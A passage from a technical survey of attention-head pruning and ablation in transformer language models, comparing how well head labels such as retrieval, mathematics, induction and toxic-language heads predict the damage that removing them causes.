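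Training many heads and then pruning them can give a better model than training with fewer heads from the start. Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the model, 48 for each type of attention, and compared each pruned model with a new one that had the same number of heads in every layer but started from random weights. The full model scored 29.6 BLEU. With 75 heads, the pruned model scored 29.62 and the new one 29.47. With 26 heads, the scores were 28.90 and 28.41. They suggest that heads are less likely to learn the important roles when there are few of them from the start. This is an interpretation of the scores, but it fits what Michel and colleagues saw when they pruned a small translation model at different stages of training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so most heads seemed about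 equally important. From the tenth epoch on, up to 40 percent of heads could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its score.

### Seventy percent of OPT-66B

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed about 70 percent of the attention heads in OPT-66B before its average accuracy changed much. The model, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, has 4,608 heads. Testing each one separately on 14 tasks would have taken too much computation, so they ranked the heads by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. They then set the outputs of the lowest-ranked heads to zero, 10 percent at a time, without retraining.

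The MLPs were much less expendable. Accuracy began to fall after the removal of about 20 percent of them when the prompt had no worked examples, and after 10 percent when it had one or five. Removing heads and MLPs together gave these losses:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
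| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

The model seems to tolerate slightly less removal when it has examples to learn from, but the table gives only a rough idea of the examples' effect because the shares differ from row to row.

Results varied more between tasks. On WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, accuracy with no examples in the prompt rose after 70 percent of the heads were removed. On MultiRC, a reading test, the full model already scored poorly, so its score could not fall much further.

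Bansal and colleagues also pruned heads for one task using the ranking from another. For COPA and Winogrande, two short tests of common sense, they used the ranking from ReCoRD, a test with long reading passages. Removing 50 percent of the heads this way did almost no harm. Removing 70 percent sharply reduced accuracy on both tests, a drop that each test's own ranking or the average ranking would have avoided. With five worked examples in the prompt, this difference faded. About half of the heads seem to have been expendable for all these tests, while whether the next fifth could be removed depended on the task, at least when the prompt had no examples.

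### Heads that are merely "inactive"

A functional label describes what a head does, but the label "inactive" means only that the head's output makes no difference. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scores for identifying inactive heads on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Six scores measure a head directly, and the other six divide the same measurements by the layer's average.

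One of the scores is the usual test for a sink head, the head's average attention weight on the first token. The first token often has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends mostly to it tends to output almost nothing. But the output also depends on the value vectors of the other tokens. If a head puts 95 percent of its attention on the first token and 5 percent on a token whose value vector has length 20, its output has length of about 1, which could be enough to matter if the other heads in the layer have outputs of similar size. A head can also spread its attention over many tokens and still output almost nothing, if their value vectors are all tiny.

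The most reliable score ignores attention weights and measures the length of the head's mixed vector $r^h_i$, averaged over the $N$ positions and compared with the $H$ heads in the same layer:

$$s_h = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r^h_i \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r^{h'}_i \rVert}$$

A head with $s_h = 0.1$ produces output vectors a tenth as long as the average in its layer. This score was among the top three for 13 of the 14 models.

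To check the scores, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed the selected heads, without retraining, while the models answered MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off 12.2 percent of heads and keep accuracy within 1 percent of the original. The share ranged from 5.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6 percent in one version of OLMo 2. When they selected heads by the first-token score, they could switch off only 4.6 percent.

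Even 12 percent is probably too high as an estimate of what one could delete. For each model, the average uses whichever score did best on the test itself, and someone who had to commit to one score beforehand would do a little worse. More importantly, the experiment selects heads afresh for every input. A head that is idle during a history question may be busy during an algebra question, and permanent pruning would remove it for both. (The method also saves no computation as it stands, since the model has to compute a head's output before anyone can measure its length.)

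Another weakness of the first-token score was that it flagged heads in different layers on different datasets. The team set each score's threshold to flag 15 percent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The first-token score flagged mostly late-layer heads on MMLU, but many early-layer heads on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The score based on output length flagged about the same share of each layer on every dataset.

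### Why the upper layers have heads to spare

The first-token score misses many inactive heads, but the heads it ranks highest seem mostly expendable. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ablated single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing heads with high sink scores hardly changed MMLU accuracy. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects, including some noticeable drops in accuracy.

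The high scores clustered in the deeper layers, and Sok and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies could remove so much from those layers. They suggest that by then the model's interpretation of the text is largely fixed, and many heads have no more information to retrieve. Those heads can place their unused attention on the first token without harm, because it has a fixed position and no meaning of its own.

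This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and the paper does not derive why sinks gather in the deeper layers. The pattern is also less reliable near the input. Removing some early heads in Llama-3.1-8B, such as L0H31 in the map above, can hurt performance even though they have high sink scores.

Sok and colleagues turned their finding into a pruning method. They zero the output weights of the heads with the highest sink scores, except in the first and last layers, without retraining the model. Removing a quarter of the heads this way lowered the average score on eight multiple-choice tests from 71.6 to 69.4 percent in Gemma-3-12B and from 67.3 to 63.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's perplexity also rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Removing a quarter of the complete layers, including their MLPs, was far worse, lowering Llama's average score to 39.0 percent and raising its perplexity to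 about 2,000.

On multiple-choice tests, this method beat two adapted pruning methods that rank parts of the model by the size of their weights or activations. Sok and colleagues didn't compare it with ranking heads by the length of their output. On the same Llama model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off 17.1 percent of heads before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1 percent when they chose heads by output length, but only 8.6 percent when they chose them by attention to the first token. A permanent pruning method that uses output length would be worth testing.

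### HARP: removing attention from whole layers

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, don't score individual heads at all. Their method, HARP, takes the highest layers and deletes the query and key weights of every head there. The value and output weights stay. Without queries and keys, no position can look at any other, so each one receives only its own value:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \alpha\, W_O W_V\, x_i$$

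Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output weights of the whole layer. The factor $\alpha$ is needed because attention normally averages many value vectors, which changes the length of the result. Liu and Liu start at the top layer, try values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keep the one with the lowest perplexity, and move down a layer. They don't retrain any weights, and the search takes less than two hours on one GPU for eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

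Those eight layers contain a quarter of the model's heads, but their query and key weights make up only 3.3 percent of all its weights. The search chose $\alpha = 0.8$ for the last layer, 0.2 for the layer below it, and 0 or 0.1 for the other six. Rescaling therefore removes nearly all of the attention output in most of these layers. It leaves most of the output in the last layer, which Sok and colleagues also chose to spare.

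Average accuracy fell from 65.6 to 64.0 percent on six multiple-choice tests, but from 43.1 to 31.1 percent on five tests that require a written answer. Without the rescaling, the averages were 60.4 percent on multiple choice and 3.4 percent on written answers. The choice of layers also mattered. Removing the bottom eight instead of the top eight, again without rescaling, lowered the multiple-choice average to 32.7 percent.

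The pruned model gained more speed on longer texts. It was 16.7 percent faster on 65,536 tokens and about 4 percent faster on 1,024.

Liu and Liu propose that upper layers can do without attention because the vectors at all positions become nearly parallel. Each query then matches all keys about equally, and attention becomes a plain average over the text. This can't be the mechanism that Sok and colleagues describe, since a head that spreads its attention evenly is the opposite of a sink head. The measured sink scores favour the sink explanation for these models. Liu and Liu support their explanation with studies in which upper layers change each token's vector very little, but this doesn't show that the vectors of different tokens resemble each other.

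### Why the answer depends on the test

Results for the two most recent methods show how the same pruned models score on multiple-choice tests and on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Heads removed | Multiple choice, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 1/4 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 49.7 → 36.2 |
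| Mistral-7B-v0.3, HARP | 1/4 | 65.7 → 64.6 | 36.5 → 23.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, HARP | 1/7 | 67.6 → 66.8 | 78.3 → 62.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, HARP | 1/7 | 69.1 → 69.0 | 68.3 → 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sink-aware | 1/8 | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, sink-aware | 1/8 | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Removing these heads from Qwen3-4B lowers its score by 0.6 points on one kind of test and by 54 on the other, so someone who looked only at the third column would wrongly conclude that the heads were useless.

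Part of the reason is that a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly just by giving the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones. It can also score well above zero by guessing. Winogrande, for instance, has two options per question, so guessing scores about 50 percent, and the Llama model without attention in its bottom eight layers scored 50.4 percent.

Written answers also give errors more chances to build up, which is how Liu and Liu explain the gap. An answer in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, usually ends within 16 tokens, while a GSM8K solution often needs up to 256. If pruning added a 1 percent chance per token of a mistake that the model can't recover from, 85 percent of 16-token answers would avoid one ($0.99^{16}$), compared with only 8 percent of 256-token answers ($0.99^{256}$).

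Length alone can't explain the loss, though. Programs are long too, but the pruned Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell only from 34.8 to 34.1 percent, while its GSM8K score fell by a third. Perhaps some of the removed heads mattered more for mathematics than for programming, but an average over all heads can't show whether they did.

This limits what can be concluded from the 70 percent figure for OPT-66B. None of the 14 tests required a long written answer, and several have only two options. The result may well hold for such tests, but they did not measure whether the pruned model could still write a coherent page.

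Differences in architecture and use are further reasons not to apply the 2019 figures to current models. In the translation model, the most expendable heads were in encoder self-attention, while encoder-decoder attention was the only route from the source sentence to the translation. Most of today's language models have no separate encoder. The same self-attention heads process the prompt and carry information to the answer, so there is no large group of heads that can be pruned without affecting that route. Unlike a translation model, a general model also has many tasks, and it may need a head for one that no one has tested.

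It's less clear how the amount of training affects the number of heads a model can lose. Bansal and colleagues take their result as a sign that large models of the time may have been undertrained. If so, better-trained models should need more of their heads. But in the small translation model of Michel and colleagues, heads became more expendable as training went on. That model was trained repeatedly on the same small dataset, so the finding may not apply to a language model that is continually trained on new text. The number of heads could matter as well. Sok and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3-4B was more sensitive than Llama-3.1-8B to losing a head with a low sink score because it has fewer heads (272 versus 1,024).

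Retraining also affects how much worse a model gets, as it did for Voita and colleagues. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 124 million weights. Halfway through training, they took the quarter of heads whose attention patterns varied least between inputs and fixed each pattern at its average. The values could still change with the input, and training continued. The final perplexity was only 0.77 percent higher than with ordinary attention. Deleting the same heads gave a worse result for the same amount of training text. So a head with a nearly constant attention pattern can still be useful, because it keeps moving information between positions.

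In runs with more ordinary training before the intervention, deleting the heads with the lowest gradient scores (the 2019 method) gave a lower perplexity than holding patterns fixed. But when Li and colleagues trained the models to recall eight pairs of items and tested them on 24 to 64 pairs, the model with fixed patterns did better than both pruned models.

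## Does removing heads labelled with a function damage that function?

Removing heads labelled with a function damages that function in most experiments, but the amount of damage varies widely. Switching off five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B can halve the model's score on word problems, while switching off five heads chosen for biology lowers its score on biology questions by half a point. A large drop doesn't prove that a label is right, because removing the same number of random heads might do similar harm, and removing a head that the whole model depends on lowers almost any score. A convincing experiment therefore includes a random-head control and measures other abilities, but few studies do both thoroughly.

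### Five heads for mathematics

Bair and colleagues zeroed the five top-ranked mathematics heads in three of Meta's Llama models and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They then did the same with the five top-ranked programming heads. The table gives averages over three runs. The "general" columns show the change in points on four common benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | General | MBPP, before → after | General |
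|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | −1.0 | 58.4 → 46.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | −1.3 | 46.2 → 35.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | −1.0 | 32.2 → 25.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | −0.2 | 36.0 → 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | −1.0 | 37.6 → 2.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | −0.7 | 53.6 → 4.6 | −1.8 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B has a random-head control. Switching off five random heads lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a spread of about 6 points, while switching off the mathematics heads lowered it by 40.6. The choice of heads therefore accounts for roughly 35 points of the loss. On the four general benchmarks, switching off random heads lowered scores by 1.1 points on average, about as much as switching off the mathematics heads. We would therefore expect a similar small general loss from switching off any five heads.

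This test is partly circular because the search selects heads whose removal lowers GSM8K scores. Bair and colleagues searched with 100 problems and tested on the full dataset, which guards against heads selected by chance, but the heads could still be mislabelled. An effect on another dataset is better evidence that the label is right. Removing the GSM8K heads from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its score on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums rather than word problems, by 60.2 points from 85.3. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points and scores on the general benchmarks by only 0.2.

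Transfer fails in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing its GSM8K heads lowers its GSM8K score by two thirds but its Arithmetic score by only 2 points, from 51.7. Its five GSM8K heads and five Arithmetic heads don't overlap, whereas the two lists for Llama-3.2-3B share two heads. So the 1B model's GSM8K heads don't do the adding and subtracting. They might help it follow the story or keep track of the steps in its solution.

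In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only heads L15H13 and L16H21 lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points. These are the operand-copying heads that Nikankin and colleagues traced in Llama-3-8B using a completely different method. This is probably the best example in the literature of a label that predicts damage, because the label is based on a known mechanism.

The largest drop in the table, 60.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, is a less convincing example. Four of the five mathematics heads listed for this model are in the first two layers (L0H0, L0H15, L0H25 and L1H20), and L0H25 is also listed for rhyming. All later layers depend on the first ones, so some of these heads may do something more basic than mathematics.

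Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise their skills more strongly, but their mathematics results don't support this very well. Llama-3.2-1B loses 69 percent of its original score, the 3B model 62 percent and the 8B model 52 percent. Qwen-2.5-14B loses fewer points than either of the smaller Qwen models. Five heads are also a larger share of a small model (the 1B model has 512), so the comparison isn't quite fair, whether it is used for or against their conclusion.

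### Programming, swearing and dangerous knowledge

Removing the programming heads from the Llama models does much less damage than removing the mathematics heads. Llama-3.1-8B loses 11.7 points on MBPP and 15.9 on HumanEval, the other programming test, still well above the 1.2 and 2.7 points it loses when random heads are removed. In one run, removing the top-ranked programming head alone lowered the score by only 1.4 points and removing all five lowered it by 16.0, whereas removing the top mathematics head alone lowered it by 28.1. This model doesn't seem to have a programming counterpart to L15H13.

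The Qwen models, by contrast, almost stop producing working programs, and Qwen-2.5-14B scores zero in every run. The paper doesn't explain why the families differ. Qwen may concentrate programming in a few heads. Or removing the heads may only stop it from writing code in the expected format, which would also lower its score because MBPP gives credit only for programs that pass its tests. A second programming test could help separate these explanations, but the per-dataset results for Qwen don't include one.

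Swearing looks very localised. Without its five swearing heads, Llama-3.1-8B produces 80 percent fewer swear words, and its general benchmark scores fall by half a point. However, the swearing score doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses to swear and one that has lost the ability. The results also vary a lot between runs in some models. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the drop is 32.6 percent with a standard deviation of 30.2. Rhyming is in between. Removing the rhyming heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its rhyming score by 18.3 points, from 65.5, and its general benchmark scores by 2.7.

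Some abilities seem to have no dedicated attention heads. Removing the five top-ranked heads for each subject from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. None of Bair and colleagues' search methods produced a large drop, so a poor search is unlikely to be the only reason the drops were small.

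### How selective is the damage?

The main evidence that other abilities survive is the general score, which averages HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a short scene), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU. All four only require the model to choose among given answers, and pruned models can do well on such tests while failing at those that require longer written answers.

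Removing the mathematics heads and testing programming, and vice versa, would help show whether each set of heads is specific to its label, but the per-dataset results are blank for both tests. Some "mathematics" heads may therefore be used for writing out any solution in several steps. The drop on plain sums is evidence against this for Llama-3.1-8B, but the case is less clear for the other models.

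Removing a head can badly damage specific abilities while barely changing the general score. Switching off L0H27 in Qwen-2.5-14B lowers the programming score by 44.5 points and the mathematics score by 19.7, but the general score by only 1.9. Switching off the model's five programming heads together lowers the general score by slightly more, 2.2 points. Judged by the general score, L0H27 would therefore look like a selective programming head, although Bair and colleagues classed it as universal.

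An average can also hide a large loss on one benchmark. Removing the programming heads of Qwen-2.5-7B lowers its average general score by 3.7 points, but its HellaSwag score falls by 9.1 points and its MMLU score by 0.6.

The task-specific lists are also selective partly because Bair and colleagues first removed the universal heads from them. Someone who runs the search for a single task can't apply that filter, and could easily include L1H29 in a list of mathematics heads for Llama-3.1-8B.

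Finally, damage shows only that a head is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Someone pruning a model can therefore use a list like this to identify certain heads to keep, but not to determine which of the others are safe to delete.

### Universal heads, and heads for answering with a letter

Bair and colleagues found universal heads in all three Llama models and in two of the three Qwen models. Nearly all are in the first two layers. Removing one tends to break the model's output rather than make its answers slightly worse. Without head L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B answers every MBPP problem with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. On HumanEval, it prints only backticks, the marks that open a code block. On multiple-choice tests, it gives all the options extremely low probabilities.

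Removing a universal head can also leave abilities other than swearing largely intact. Removing L1H31 from the same model reduces Arithmetic and HumanEval scores to zero and lowers HellaSwag by 47.8 points, but lowers MMLU by only 0.2. Removing any one of the model's three universal heads changes its rhyming score by no more than a point. The "universal" label describes how a head behaved on a particular set of tests, and a different set could have produced a different list of universal heads.

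The small Llama models provide the opposite case, a head that seems specialised in a subject and isn't. When Bair and colleagues searched for WMDP heads in Llama-3.2-3B, the same one or two heads dominated the results for all three subjects. This is what happens when L0H14 is off:

| Test | Before | Change without L0H14 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | −41.1 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | −20.3 |
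| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | −36.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | −1.3 |

The first four scores fall to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options. Bair and colleagues call L0H14 a head for knowledge-based multiple choice. Someone who had tested only biology would have called it a biology head and might have thought that removing it makes the model safer.

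ARC Challenge also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but its score doesn't change, probably because its format is different. In their usual versions, MMLU and WMDP require the letter of the right option, while ARC compares the probabilities of the full answers. If so, L0H14 helps connect letters with answers, and the model's knowledge of biology could still be intact. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head, L0H22, but Bair and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1-8B.

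### Retrieval heads

Researchers have tested competing labels against each other most directly for long-context retrieval. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the retrieval head, reported that models without these heads failed to find a hidden sentence and made up answers, while removing random other heads did not have this effect. Removing retrieval heads also impaired reasoning in written steps, because the model has to look back at the question and its earlier steps. It had less effect on answering questions from memory.

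Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two lists of 32 heads, each about 3 percent of the model's total. Removing the heads with the highest copying scores, as Wu and colleagues define them, caused only a modest decline, but removing the heads that attend most strongly from the question to the relevant passages made the model fail almost completely. This is striking because the copying scores were measured on the hidden-sentence test itself, while the other list came from questions about chat histories.

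This comparison has no random-head control, but removing the heads on the copying-score list partly serves as one, because it shows that the model can lose 32 heads without collapsing. The two lists share only 8 heads, but the top 64 heads by each score have 32 in common, so the copying score seems to identify many of the right heads but rank them too low.

Both scores use only attention, so they don't measure what a head adds to the model's representation. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) give an example in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. The text connects a person called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model must infer that connection to answer the question. One head puts 30 percent of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing that favours the answer "Yuki". Another puts only 8 percent there, but what it adds strongly favours "Yuki". The first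 head gets the higher attention-based score, although the answer comes from the second.

Their method, LOCOS, splits a head's direct push on the right answer token $t$ by the position $j$ that it comes from:

$$\phi^h_j = A^h_{ij}\; u_t \cdot W_O^h v_j$$

It then compares the hidden sentence with the rest of the text. If the sentence has $n$ tokens and the whole context has $N$, the score is

$$S_h = \sum_{j \in \text{sentence}} \phi^h_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{sentence}} \phi^h_j$$

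averaged over all the answer tokens that the model gets right. The fraction scales the second sum to a stretch of text as long as the sentence. A head that favours "Yuki" equally from every position, for instance because it promotes names in general, gets a score of zero.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the hidden sentence. They replaced each selected head's query with that head's average query, so the head still ran but could no longer search for anything specific. They scored 800 new answers by ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the reference answer appears in the right order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

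| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L, 5 heads off | ROUGE-L, 50 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Same comparison, attention only | no figure | 0.148 |
| Copying score, from literal hidden sentences | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| Random | 0.358 to 0.402 at all depths | 0.358 to 0.402 at all depths |

Fifty heads are about 4 percent of this model. The copying score does little better than chance at first, as expected on a benchmark where copying doesn't help. The score in the attention-only row uses the LOCOS formula with the attention weight in place of $\phi$, and it closes about half of the gap between the NoLiMa copying score and LOCOS. So part of the improvement comes from comparing the sentence with the rest of the text, and the remainder comes from measuring what the head adds.

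Results on the other five models are more mixed. Removing the heads LOCOS picks does clearly more damage than removing those the attention-only version picks on Qwen3-32B (a score of 0.077 against 0.346 with 50 heads off) and on Gemma-3-12B. The damage is about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version does more damage, leaving a score of 0.118 after 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that measuring the output makes the ranking more reliable across models, not that it always finds more important heads.

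They also address the objection that their test is circular. LOCOS picks heads that push towards the answer, so removing them might lower the answer's score even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. As a control, they removed the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer from elsewhere in the text. The model then did about as well as with random heads removed. This control may be weaker than it looks, because the formula also gives a negative score to a head that pushes against the answer from the hidden sentence, and nobody would expect removing such a head to hurt the model's performance.

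The damage carries over to other tests of long text. Turning off the 50 LOCOS heads lowers Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several passages, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which scatters facts through a long document. Turning off random heads changes these scores by at most 0.05. On Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1, turning off the heads selected by LOCOS does more damage on some benchmarks, while turning off those selected by an attention score does more on others.

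Abilities that don't need retrieval stayed at their original level. Gema and colleagues tested them with short questions about which country a city belongs to, popular trivia, and sums such as 47 + 23. The results show that the model hasn't broken down in general, but they don't show whether it can still do tasks that involve a long text but no searching, such as continuing a story in the same style.

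The LOCOS list is also more useful for identifying a group of heads than for ranking single heads. Its top 10 shares only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B with the top 10 from activation patching, which tests heads individually.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

Induction heads are the best-known case of a label that explained less than people thought. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads might produce most in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Their causal evidence was strongest for very small models without MLPs, and their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

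A rival explanation involves function-vector heads, which output a vector that represents a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding this vector to a prompt without any examples can make the model perform the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models to compare their effects. Accuracy on prompts with a few worked examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

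Induction heads had looked more important for two reasons. First, some heads score highly on both measures, so removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Removing only the induction heads that don't overlap does much less harm. Second, "in-context learning" can mean different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Induction heads improve that score by repeating names and phrases from earlier in the text. Inferring from three examples that the task is to give opposites is a different ability, and a head might well help with one but not the other.

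The two kinds of head are related, however. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, and suggest that induction may help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. A map that is correct early in training could therefore be wrong by the end.

### Labels for steps of reasoning

The eight functions in *Cognitive Mirrors* are much broader than copying a number. To test its labels, the research team multiplied the outputs of the labelled heads by a tiny factor such as 0.001, which is practically zero ablation. They compared this with masking an equal number of random heads. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-instruct:

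| Function | Heads on the map | Answers unaffected, labelled heads off | Answers unaffected, random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 118 | 8% | 85% |
| Knowledge recall | 105 | 38% | 84% |
| Calculation | 59 | 66% | 83% |
| Inference | 139 | 53% | 70% |
| Logical reasoning | 142 | 5% | 55% |
| Decision-making | 124 | 5% | 91% |

These percentages, which the paper calls accuracy, are based on how similar the model's answers stay to its answers before masking, whether or not those earlier answers were right. An answer counts as unaffected if it is similar enough, so a correct answer in very different words might count as damaged.

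The difference between masking labelled heads and masking random heads is by far the largest for retrieval and decision-making. For calculation and inference, it is only 17 percentage points. In other models, masking labelled heads sometimes did less damage than masking random ones. Masking the calculation heads of Llama-3.2-3B left 80 percent of answers unaffected, compared with 70 percent for random heads. The same was true, by small margins, of the logic heads of Qwen3-8B and the recall heads of Yi-1.5-6B.

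The team also swapped the recall and retrieval labels to test whether the damage was specific. It was specific in Qwen3-8B, where masking the recall heads left 30 percent of recall answers unaffected and masking the retrieval heads left 58 percent, slightly more than masking random heads did. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads left only 33 percent of recall answers unaffected, compared with 38 percent when the recall heads were masked, though a finer measure of similarity in meaning gives the opposite order. "Retrieval" is therefore too narrow a description of what those 118 heads do in the Llama model.

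A chain of subquestions partly explains this. When the retrieval heads were masked from the start, the model's accuracy fell to zero on the later steps of calculation, inference, logic and decision-making. The model may still have had those later skills but no usable facts to apply them to. Masking the heads for semantic understanding did less damage, leaving 67 percent accuracy in calculation and 88 percent in inference.

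In a separate experiment, the team found that masking the retrieval heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57 percent to zero on 49 questions whose answers appear word for word in a paragraph. Masking the calculation heads lowered its score on 100 GSM8K problems from 82 to 38 percent. The experiment did not include a control that masked random heads. If the team masked all 59 calculation heads, it needed about twelve times as many heads as Bair and colleagues to do roughly the same damage. Many of the heads the probe selected may carry information that the model never uses.

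### Heads for countries and toxic language

Basile and colleagues choose heads by the words their outputs resemble, and they use the most careful random control of all these studies. For every selection, they draw ten random sets from the remaining heads, matching the selection's number of heads in each layer. Removing early heads is often more harmful than removing late ones, so a control that isn't matched by layer can make a list of early heads look better than it is.

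However, reversing the sign of a head's output, as they do, isn't quite removal. If the residual stream would normally contain $x + \text{out}^h$, ablation leaves $x$, while reversal leaves

$$x - \text{out}^h = (x + \text{out}^h) - 2\,\text{out}^h$$

This changes the residual stream twice as much as ablating the heads would, and pushes it away from the concept. Some of the damage may therefore come from that push, and ablating the same heads would probably do less damage.

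In Mistral-7B, reversing eight country heads, or 0.8 percent of all heads, noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country, while reversing the random sets had no significant effect. Performance on other questions also fell, but by less. This is to be expected, since a question can involve a country without having one as its answer.

For toxic language, Basile and colleagues started from an incomplete list of offensive words taken from the model's own replies. On a benchmark of prompts written to provoke toxic replies, reversing 8, 16 and 32 heads reduced the number of toxic replies to 83, 68 and 49 percent of the original. With random heads, the number stayed between 95 and 97 percent. With heads ranked by the plain logit lens, it fell to 81, 73 and 68 percent, so the team's more elaborate ranking did better only with 16 and 32 heads. Words the team had kept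 out of the selection also became rarer, which suggests that the heads handle offensive language in general and not just the listed words.

The method also works on models that describe images. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while the captions kept more than 80 percent of their quality score. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Changing heads chosen for recognising handwritten digits also affected the recognition of house numbers and traffic signs, which often contain digits, so the damage matched the meaning of the label across quite different pictures.

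### Which labels predict damage best?

To make the results comparable, the next table shows each one as the share of the original score that the model lost. For toxic language, it shows the reduction in toxic replies.

| Label and model | Heads | Loss on the target | Loss with random heads | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-literal retrieval, Qwen3-8B (Gema and colleagues) | 50 | 100% | at most 11% | short questions unchanged |
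| Literal copying, same model and test | 50 | 27% | at most 11% | no figure |
| Swearing, Llama-3.1-8B (Bair and colleagues) | 5 | 80% | no figure | −0.5 points |
| Mathematics, same model | 5 | 52% | 8% | −1.0 points |
| Programming, same model | 5 | 20% | 2% | −0.7 points |
| Hazardous biology, same model | 5 | 1% | no figure | −1.0 points |
| Toxic language, Mistral-7B (Basile and colleagues) | 32, reversed | 51% | 5% | no figure |

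Labels predict damage best when they describe information that a head moves from one place to another, such as an operand or a fact in a long document. Only attention can move information between positions, so if few heads carry it, removing them leaves the model no other way to get it. Labels for hazardous biology predict damage poorly. A memorised fact doesn't have to come from the prompt, and earlier studies that Basile and colleagues cite located such facts mainly in the MLPs, so removing heads may leave the knowledge in place.

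Broad labels such as "inference" or "programming" are worse at predicting what removing a head will damage, presumably because they cover many different operations. Two programs may require different steps, and each head is important for only some of them. A broad skill can still collapse when one part of it is missing, as calculation did without retrieval, but that damage doesn't reliably show what the missing head did.

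How researchers obtained the label matters just as much. "Retrieval head" can refer to three different lists of heads for the same model, and in the tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the original copying score was the worst predictor of damage. Scores that include a head's effect on the answer tend to predict damage better than scores based on where it attends, though Gemma-3-27B is an exception. Ablation searches find the smallest damaging sets, but because they select heads by the damage their removal causes, that damage doesn't show that the label fits. The best evidence for the label is a second test of the same skill together with tests of several other skills. "Operand head" in Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to meeting this standard, since researchers had already worked out the mechanism in a separate study and the damage carried over from word problems to plain sums.

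## Why does removing a head sometimes do no harm, or even help?

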